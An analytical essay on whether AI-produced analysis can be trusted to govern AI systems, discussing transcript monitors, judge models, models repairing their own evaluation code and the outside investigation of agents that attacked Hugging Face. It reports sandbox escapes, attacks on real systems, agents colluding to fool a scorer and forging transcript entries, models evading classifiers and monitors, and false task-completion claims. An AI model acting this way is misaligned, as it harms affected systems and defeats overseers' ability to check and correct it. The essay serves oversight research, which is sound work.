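# Can AI-produced analysis be trusted in governing the AI systems that produce it?

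## What AI-produced analysis is and where it enters AI governance

AI-produced analysis is any classification, score, summary, code or written judgement that an AI system produces and people use as evidence for a decision. In AI governance, the decision is about an AI system, such as whether to release it, how closely to monitor it, or whether it has crossed a danger threshold that its developer set in advance. The analysing model is the system that does the analysis, and the analysed model is the system it examines. When both are the same model, or versions of it, the result is called self-analysis. Developers use AI-produced analysis on their own models, and outside investigators who check on developers now use it too.

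### From record to decision

On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that Fable is available to everybody and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports part of the evidence on the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by getting out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Three outside bodies also tested the model before release: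 the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low.

Somebody has to select records from 1,800 test runs, classify, summarise and judge them, write up the result as "low", and act on it. An AI system can do part of each step, and Anthropic's documents from several releases show how.

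The usual record is a transcript, which stores what a model was told, reasoned, did and answered in one run. An AI system can select transcripts for analysis by searching a store of them for signs of trouble. Whichever way transcripts are selected, the choice limits what any later finding can be about. In a pilot that gave researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR a view of how people use Claude, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each partner. It left out all data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the analysis could show nothing about business use.

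In the next step, classification, a model labels each record, for example as "harmless" or "attempted to get round a restriction". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught rare cases of it working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Summaries then make the labelled material short enough for a person to read, but anyone who reads only the summary misses the details it leaves out. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, a Claude-based agent produced thousands of simulated interactions, and the researchers assessed them using Claude's summaries and their own manual review.

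Developers use judge models to score or compare the outputs of other models. The page *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an audit that Anthropic used in the spring of 2026. People wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions, and each tested model went through 2,300 sessions drawn from them. In every session, an investigator model played the user, made up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model then scored the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including safety, honesty and character.

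The scores end up in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on robustness, hallucinations, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and how far observers can monitor its reasoning. A sentence in a card may summarize thousands of judge scores. For example, based on the automated audit, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Opus 5. The model can also comment on the write-up. The contents page of one Anthropic card lists a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

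People then decide how to act on the analysis. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's card, describes this process at Anthropic. One team evaluates specific capabilities, and a stress-testing team criticises its work. The result goes to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, third parties contribute, and the chief executive decides. In other cases, analysis leads to action much more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains how the company restarted reinforcement learning (training by reward) after a pause in its riskier training environments. Some high-risk environments stayed shut until people could review them by hand, but most of the training resumed once a new classifier was monitoring it, so coverage by an AI system was in effect the condition for resuming.

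Company leadership is the nearest user of AI-produced analysis. In general, users further away see less of the original record, though they have more at stake in an honest answer. A board of directors has to work from what management gives it, and outside evaluators often start from the developer's own report. Regulators are further away still, though *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) counts the EU's AI Act among the frameworks that increasingly rely on audits. Rival developers may soon use such analysis too. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its progress and proposed embedding evaluators in each company to make the slowdown verifiable. A company that slows down because the evaluators at a competitor found that the competitor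 was doing so is relying on analysis of records it will never see.

### Why people hand the work over

AI is used for this analysis because there is too much material for people to read. About 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the company's bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To find out what had happened, the company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to analyze what the humans had typed. One person reading an exchange a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 1,100 years to read them all.

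Hiring more readers helps only to a limited extent, since many transcripts are long and technical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as an auditor with none. He recommends giving auditors access to people who can tell them where to look. That would narrow the search, but it would also let the examined company's staff steer it, and nobody would have read the remaining documents. The practical alternative to AI-produced analysis is therefore often a small sample read by humans.

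### Who is analysing whom

The analysing model can be the same model as the one it analyses, or one from the same family, meaning that the two come from one developer and share training data, methods or ancestry. It can also come from another developer, as when Claude tested OpenAI's models, or be built or held by a neutral party.

Outside investigators can rely on a model from the developer they are investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. About 5% of those agents were GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and about 95% were an unreleased OpenAI model. Anthropic instead investigated its own models in-house, using Claude to review millions of their transcripts.

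The relation between the analysing model and the model it analyses affects what could go wrong. A model that reads its own transcripts may find the reasoning in them natural for the same reasons that it produced that reasoning. A competitor's model is less exposed to this problem, but its developer gains from an unfavourable verdict. A public institute is more neutral, but its independence depends on whether it trained the model or only holds a copy. An institute that stores a fixed copy of a developer's model on its own machines controls the version, the instructions and the logs. It does not control the training, so the copy keeps any slant that the developer put in, knowingly or not. Only an institute that trained its own model would avoid that slant, and it would probably have to accept a weaker model. An investigator who rents a developer's model over the internet controls neither the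 training nor the version, instructions and logs.

### Accurate, honest, independent

People who ask whether they can trust an analysis tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether the analysis is accurate, meaning that its findings match what the analysed model did. The second is whether it is honest, meaning that it reports what the analysing model found and how, without distorting either to serve another purpose. The third is whether it is independent, meaning that the examined party has no influence over who examines, what they see, which tools they use or what they may publish. An analysis can meet one of these standards and fail another, because accuracy concerns the analysed model, honesty concerns the conduct of the analysing model and of whoever signs the report, and independence concerns people and contracts.

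Suppose a model left its sandbox in 31 of 1,000 runs, and an overseer wants to know the number. A university laboratory investigates with its own money and choice of tools. The model it uses for the analysis reads every transcript and reports everything it finds, but doesn't recognise one unusual method of escape, so the laboratory arrives at 19, a wrong number, even though its work is honest and independent.

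Now suppose the same laboratory's model reads 200 transcripts, guesses 31, and reports that it has read all 1,000. The number is right and nobody pressured the laboratory, but the report misstates how the model got it, and the next guess may be far off. This is a known problem, and Anthropic tracks how often its models falsely claim to have completed tasks. It says Mythos 5.1 is better in this respect than earlier models. Worse forms have appeared in simulations that Anthropic published, where models acting as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen downstream. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists a model that alters the results of AI safety research as an example of the danger under study.

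In the last case, the developer picks the reviewer, supplies the material and keeps a right of veto, and the reviewer candidly and correctly reports 31, so the review lacks only independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under similar terms on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but much less so about the arrangement, because readers cannot see reviews that a developer has vetoed. Readers often cannot tell what the terms were, either. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and disclosure of how the auditors were selected and paid averaged 0.15.

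Measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes at least two numbers. Recall is the share of real cases that the reviewer finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. If 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct and a reviewer flags 50, 30 of them correctly, its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 20 out of 960, or about 2%. Even a 2% rate would produce more than two and a half million false alarms across 133 million mostly harmless exchanges. Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many real cases there were, which is usually what the review was supposed to find out.

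### What a reader can check

Some claims in an analysis are so easy to verify that it hardly matters who produced the analysis or why. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 81.3%, a relative increase of 10.2%, and a reader can calculate the last figure from the other two. A quotation can be checked against the transcript it came from. Counts are nearly as easy to check. An escape rate of 3.1% over 1,800 scenarios comes to about 56 cases, and an analysing model can list them so that a person with access can open each one.

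However, only the reported cases are easy to check. Opening 56 transcripts shows whether those 56 are real, but not whether the reviewer missed escapes among the other 1,700 or so. Decision-makers most want to read that no further cases were found, and somebody must repeat the search to check that claim.

Judgements of severity, intent and likelihood are harder, because two competent readers can agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential material, so lack of access does not obviously explain the disagreement. Its companion study, METR's *Independent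 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. On the November release, Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the "low" rating for misalignment but disputes Anthropic's decision on a threshold for automated research, and describes the procedure behind such decisions as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Nobody has published a rule for turning 3.1% into "low". That figure may also not hold in ordinary use, because the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

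Intention is even harder to establish. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. It suggested that the models had believed the targets were simulated, because their written reasoning repeatedly said so. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, though every quotation behind it was genuine. After re-running the episodes with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards the convenient answer, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

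Judge scores are judgements, although they look like counts. Anyone with the scores can recompute an average over 2,300 sessions, but each score is an assessment of how misleading or harmful a piece of behaviour was. If the judge model is consistently too lenient, adding more sessions will make the average more precise without correcting that bias.

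## How developers use their models to assess their models

Anthropic has described its models helping with the company's own assessments by repairing the software that runs the tests, reading transcripts, rating how much of the company's research AI does, and reviewing the text of a finished assessment. Each task is closer to the final judgement than the one before it, and a mistake in an early task carries into the later ones.

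### Repairing the tests

Evaluating a model requires software to set up the test environment, give the model its tasks, record what it does and score the result, and this software often breaks. In its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it used the model extensively, through its coding agent Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. This is self-analysis in a strict sense, since the model worked on the software used to evaluate it.

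Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model in this position could influence its own evaluation. It thinks the risk was not significant with Opus 4.6, because it believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason is partly circular. Much of the evidence came from evaluations that Anthropic ran in-house, and a model with dangerous goals would have had a chance to spoil them. How much this matters depends on how often it would succeed. Suppose that one model in 100 has dangerous goals, and that sound tests catch 90% of those models with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability of dangerous goals from 1% to about 0.1%. If a dangerous model could prevent half of these detections, the tests would catch only 45%, and a clean result would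 lower the probability to about 0.55%. If it could prevent all of them, a clean result would leave the probability at 1%, and the argument would depend entirely on the first reason, the belief about training. That belief is less exposed to the problem but not free of it, because it presumably draws on assessments of earlier models, and Anthropic says its reliance on models in evaluation has been growing.

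The UK's AI Security Institute and two private evaluators, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, also tested Opus 4.6. A model's repairs to code at Anthropic don't in themselves change what these outside testers observe. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission, and that it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. A model tampering with the tests to look safe would have had reason to hide both findings, so their presence in the results is slight evidence against tampering. However, the finding about side tasks also implies that tampering would have been harder to notice.

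Later events made the clean result less reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside parties' systems during a security exercise in January, the month before the model's release. This was the fourth such incident involving Claude models. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four, so they do not contradict its February statement about dangerous goals. But it also writes that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe, which suggests that its tests catch less than one would hope.

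Neither of Anthropic's two reasons covers ordinary mistakes, which a model can make without having bad goals. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, fails in 30, and the other 10 crash because of a bug. The score is 60% if the repaired code counts crashes as failures and 67% if it leaves them out. Both choices are defensible, and a hurried engineer may never notice that the coding agent made one. Such differences matter most near a threshold. Low enough benchmark scores would have been sufficient for Anthropic to rule out "AI R&D-4", the level at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could automate that work with current or near-future tooling. This made the decision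 less dependent on code the model had repaired and more dependent on the opinions of Anthropic's own employees.

The usual safeguard is that a person reviews what the agent has done. Anthropic warns in the card that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and its later research helps show how far a person's approval can be relied on. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own leanings cannot explain a rate so far above chance. The trial does not show that experts would overlook a plain error, because it concerned choices with more than one reasonable answer.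 How to treat crashed runs is a choice of that kind.

### Reading the transcripts

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks an enormous number of times, and the transcripts can reveal habits that a few thousand test sessions would miss. Anthropic had Opus 4.7, the preceding model in the same family, summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May 2026.

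Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives a reason for caution about using Opus 4.7 to summarise transcripts. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much less likely than any previous model, including Opus 4.7, to leave flawed code unreported. Reporting on code and summarising transcripts are different tasks, but failing to mention a flaw is a serious fault in both. Opus 4.8 would not have been ideal either. Anthropic gives five examples of its shortcomings relative to human researchers, labelling two as fabrication, three as ignoring a correction and two as skipping an easy check. Some examples have more than one label.

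A summary is also limited by what the model wrote down. Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic judged the effect on behaviour to be modest but called the trend worth watching. Researchers have to study the model's internal activity to find such reasoning when the model does not write it down, and a separate section of the card presents preliminary evidence that Opus 4.8 was aware of graders without saying so.

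The largest use of AI to read transcripts came after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which the company believed Claude might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization.

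Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Four cases are too few to establish perfect recall, even though the review found all of them. A reviewer that finds only half of all real cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that finds 80% would do so about 41% of the time. The four cases were also alike in that they all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like before it ran the wider search. The first stage would have excluded any incident that left no trace of internet access in its transcript, before Claude read anything. The result is decent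 evidence that there was no long series of similar break-ins, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, which the first scan did not look for.

Automated systems also read transcripts at Anthropic every week. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go on to people. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see roughly one in every one or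 two million transcripts through this channel. Because automated reviewers select those transcripts, people can correct false alarms but are unlikely to find problems the reviewers missed.

What a model is shown can affect its judgement as much as which model is used. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning described the internet around it as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the output of each action, without its context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

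So the same model interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways, depending on whether it also saw its earlier reasoning. This is partly good news for self-analysis, because a model does not necessarily repeat its own error when it reviews the record without that reasoning. But a reviewer normally sees the reasoning too. Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

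Reviewers can still benefit from seeing the reasoning. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and reasoning is often where a bad intention first becomes visible. Reviewers could compromise by reading each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, but this roughly doubles the work, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two readings lead to different conclusions.

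Anthropic's researchers also used AI graders to classify the outputs of their follow-up experiments, for instance by whether an answer admitted possible harm to real people. They designed the graders themselves and read through flagged outputs, but could not check every output by hand. They put most trust in comparisons between experimental conditions. If a grader overcounts admissions by ten percentage points in both conditions, the difference between the conditions is still right, even though both rates are wrong. This reasoning fails if the error differs between conditions, as it might in some of these experiments. The researchers edited transcripts to include stronger signs of a real network, and those signs could influence the grader as well as the model under study.

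### Rating the company's own research

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a figure for how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development. The figure comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, for which Claude models rate how much Claude contributed.

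The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and documents, and classified 26% of its AI research and development as AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached AL5.

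The headline figure depends on how the rater separates AL3 from AL4, which requires judging how closely somebody directed the work. Slack is an imperfect record of this, because a researcher who spends an afternoon rethinking a problem and then types one short instruction appears to have given only a high-level prompt. The published figures imply that at least 64% of the work was at AL3, so if the rater wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19% instead of 26%.

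Leniency explains the rise since February less well. A rater that promoted one collaborative task in ten in August would presumably have done the same with February's records, and if much of February's work was already collaborative, that month's figure would have been well above 1%. This assumes that the same model rated both months under the same instructions, and that people kept similar records in both. If staff wrote less about their own part in the work as they got used to agents, that would also have raised the index.

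BusinessToday reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods across companies. A simple, direct test would be for people who had done a sample of the tasks to rate them on the same scale without seeing Claude's ratings, and for Anthropic to publish how often the two agreed. The company does plan to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

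METR has since studied the related question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This fits a large rise in AI-led work but does not confirm the 26%, because a model can lead many tasks that have little effect on the pace. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily take the comparison further. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

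### Reviewing the finished assessment

Reviewing the written assessment is the use closest to the final judgement. For the system cards of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, review the sections on alignment. It also gave the model access to internal discussions.

Access to staff discussions is the best argument for the exercise. An outside reader of a system card can notice that two of its claims conflict, but cannot know whether a researcher raised a worry that was left out. A reviewer that has read the discussions can compare what staff said to each other with what the company tells the public. A human colleague could do this too, but would need a lot of time and might hesitate to criticise the team's work in print for fear of harming their career. That concern did not apply to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic trained it, decided what it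 would see and published the result.

Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview copied from its earlier review unless instructed not to. When a reviewer copies a complaint from its review of one system card into its review of another, the repetition is not new evidence that the problem persists, though a reader will naturally conclude that the company failed to fix it. The same holds for praise. An instruction not to copy helps, but a reviewer that has seen its old text may still follow the same list of topics in different words. It would be safer to withhold the earlier review until the new one is complete, and then ask for a comparison.

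The document that Mythos Preview reviewed also used Mythos Preview as the standard of good behaviour. In it, Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as having an alignment profile similar to that of its "best-aligned model", Mythos Preview. It is unknown whether this made the review more lenient. Anthropic tests its models for self-preference, but a test of how a model scores outputs would not show how it responds to a flattering comparison in a long report.

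In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic interrupted the model's transcript and asked whether its actions might be doing real harm. The model admitted the possibility in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Mythos 5 is a different model, and a question about its own conduct is different from a request to review a report. Still, Anthropic could test for a similar effect by asking for each review twice, once addressed to the company and once to an outside body, and publishing both. If the reviews addressed to the outside body were consistently harsher, readers would know to discount those addressed to the company.

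A model's review also has no formal power over the decision, which for Opus 4.8 lay with the Responsible Scaling Officer. The review works only if someone at Anthropic acts on its criticism, or if outside readers notice that no one did.

### The dispute over the practice

Klain, a software tester, regards the incident investigation as a lesson in misplaced confidence. He points out that Anthropic's AI search of more than 140,000 transcripts missed behaviour it was meant to find, and he argues that a monitor got worse because it trusted the thing it was checking. The two failures differ, because the search missed a set of transcripts, while the monitor was misled by transcripts it did read. Klain connects both to a distinction some software testers draw between checking, which applies a rule fixed beforehand, and testing, an open-ended investigation in which a person can notice something no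 rule anticipated. Anthropic's account gives this criticism some support. Before the incidents, the company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, so grading its existing tests more carefully would not have produced the warning.

Defenders of the practice expect that people will not be able to do this work alone. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* traces the idea to OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" because people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic,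 proposes first building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well, a more modest target than aligning superhuman systems.

The argument from necessity is a good reason to use AI-produced analysis, but not to believe a particular result. Leike's position therefore also needs a way to establish that the model deserves trust. He is encouraged that frontier models have become more aligned with every iteration, but much of the evidence for such a trend comes from evaluations in which models increasingly do the reading, grading and repair. The trend is also uneven, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 unusually prone to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a replication of Mythos 5's incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.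 The later models' lower rates are encouraging, though both models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

Following Anthropic's published advice would answer some of the criticism. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 the company recommended that developers validate AI graders against human experts, state the statistical uncertainty, and document test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. In its own incident analysis, Anthropic had read only part of the graders' output and had warned readers to treat absolute rates from a single grader with caution. It made one part of that analysis reproducible by publishing the full Mythos 5 transcript of almost 1,900 actions, so anyone can read it or have another model do so. The 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed are not public,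 so checking them takes an outside investigator with access to the company's records. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that covers the four incidents and extends to transcripts beyond the period in which they occurred.

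## How outside investigators used a developer's model to investigate its agents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside investigators examine the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another research non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and METR published their report on August 26. Like Anthropic in its own search of transcripts, they had the developer's model do most of the reading. They also recorded the model's mistakes, often in footnotes, so their report also helps readers judge the method.

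The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they worked together to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

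### The records and the analysts

One set of records was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were pieces of files that agents had cut up to post, and once reassembled, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The other set was about 1,300 transcripts of agents' written reasoning and actions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The investigators needed both sets because the messages were dense strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without the transcript of the agent that had written them.

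Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Often, one agent split a question among sub-agents, which could split it again. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages. OpenAI did not charge for this use of the model, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000. OpenAI also switched off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, which had at first obstructed the work. An investigator with an ordinary customer account would probably have been unable to continue.

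The investigators ran what they called a sweep to look for a particular behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in chunks, listed the passages that showed the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the others, looked up the context, and wrote a document on how common and how serious the behaviour was. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a sweep.

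GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation because it was one of the models in the attack. It had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest batch the investigators received. Nearly all the others came from a research model that OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident, so the investigators could not question that model or re-run it on altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for this kind of access in general before the investigation began. Senator Josh Hawley later pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that the investigators lacked it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The report's account of the research model's motives is therefore an interpretation of text, made mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol.

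### What the investigators could confirm

The investigators had to find out how much of the incident their records covered. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each message came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the source of three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. In a larger test with about 300 messages, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

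The AI analyst had found only half of what it could have found, but its conclusion was still right because most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then supplied the larger batch, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

The investigators repeated the test on this fuller set with 100 new messages. An analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them, identified the likely author of six more, and failed on one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If the true share had been only 95%, a sample of 100 would have contained no more than one failure about 4% of the time, so the sample supports the claim, provided that the matches are real. An AI agent did the tracing in both tests, and it could have missed matches or invented them. A missed match is fairly harmless because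 it makes the records seem less complete than they are, but an invented match makes them seem more complete. For the 93 messages, at least, a person can check the match by opening the action the agent named and comparing it with the message.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and without those nobody could tell which agent had an idea first. Agents had often seen the time during their work, for instance by asking the computer for the date. An analysis agent wrote a program to collect these sightings, and the investigators estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and compared each with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in long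 stretches without any. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten sightings among them were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

This was the best check in the investigation because the analysis agents had no part in producing the 20 answers. The answers came from OpenAI, the company being examined, but it had little to gain from misstating them.

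The investigators also read many board messages themselves, along with selected passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents picked most of those passages, OpenAI researchers pointed out some, and the investigators chose a few at random. Reading a passage can show that an agent misquoted or misunderstood it, but the model still largely determined which passages they read. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

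Better records changed the findings more than any of these checks did. At the end of the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They also thought "PHASEONE", a term used all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, with nearly complete transcripts, they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had been directing the work of hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the report would have left out one of the main agents.

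### Errors in the analysis

The investigators give two main examples of agent mistakes they did not notice for some time. While preparing an early figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data. Another agent reported several differences between two sets of transcripts that turned out to be invented. A person reading the agents' write-ups would have had trouble spotting either mistake, because a figure can look complete when data is missing, and checking a claimed difference between two large sets means going back to both.

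The sweeps returned false positives and also missed real cases. One sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human to what was going on returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. None of those agents had actually alerted anyone. Another sweep, for agents that had forged entries in their own transcripts, missed several, including the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier, broader search for deception had found none of the forgeries.

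How much such errors matter depends on the claim. If the sweep for alerts had missed half of the real cases, at most about a dozen of the roughly 1,300 agents would have thought of telling anybody, and the conclusion that almost none did would still hold. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts is much less certain, because it depends mostly on what counts as interest. It was 20% or more with the final classifier, but around 50% in earlier estimates that used looser criteria.

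The finding about motive is also less secure than it looks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring. Part of its evidence comes from analysis agents, which labeled 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. The conclusion therefore depends on which motive came first. The analysis agents chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators write that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The labels alone wouldn't settle the question, but the investigators had also read the reasoning of some important agents, which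 supports their view.

Better instructions fixed some of these problems, and the investigators kept adjusting theirs. They still expect the report to contain errors they have not found.

### Adopting the agents' point of view

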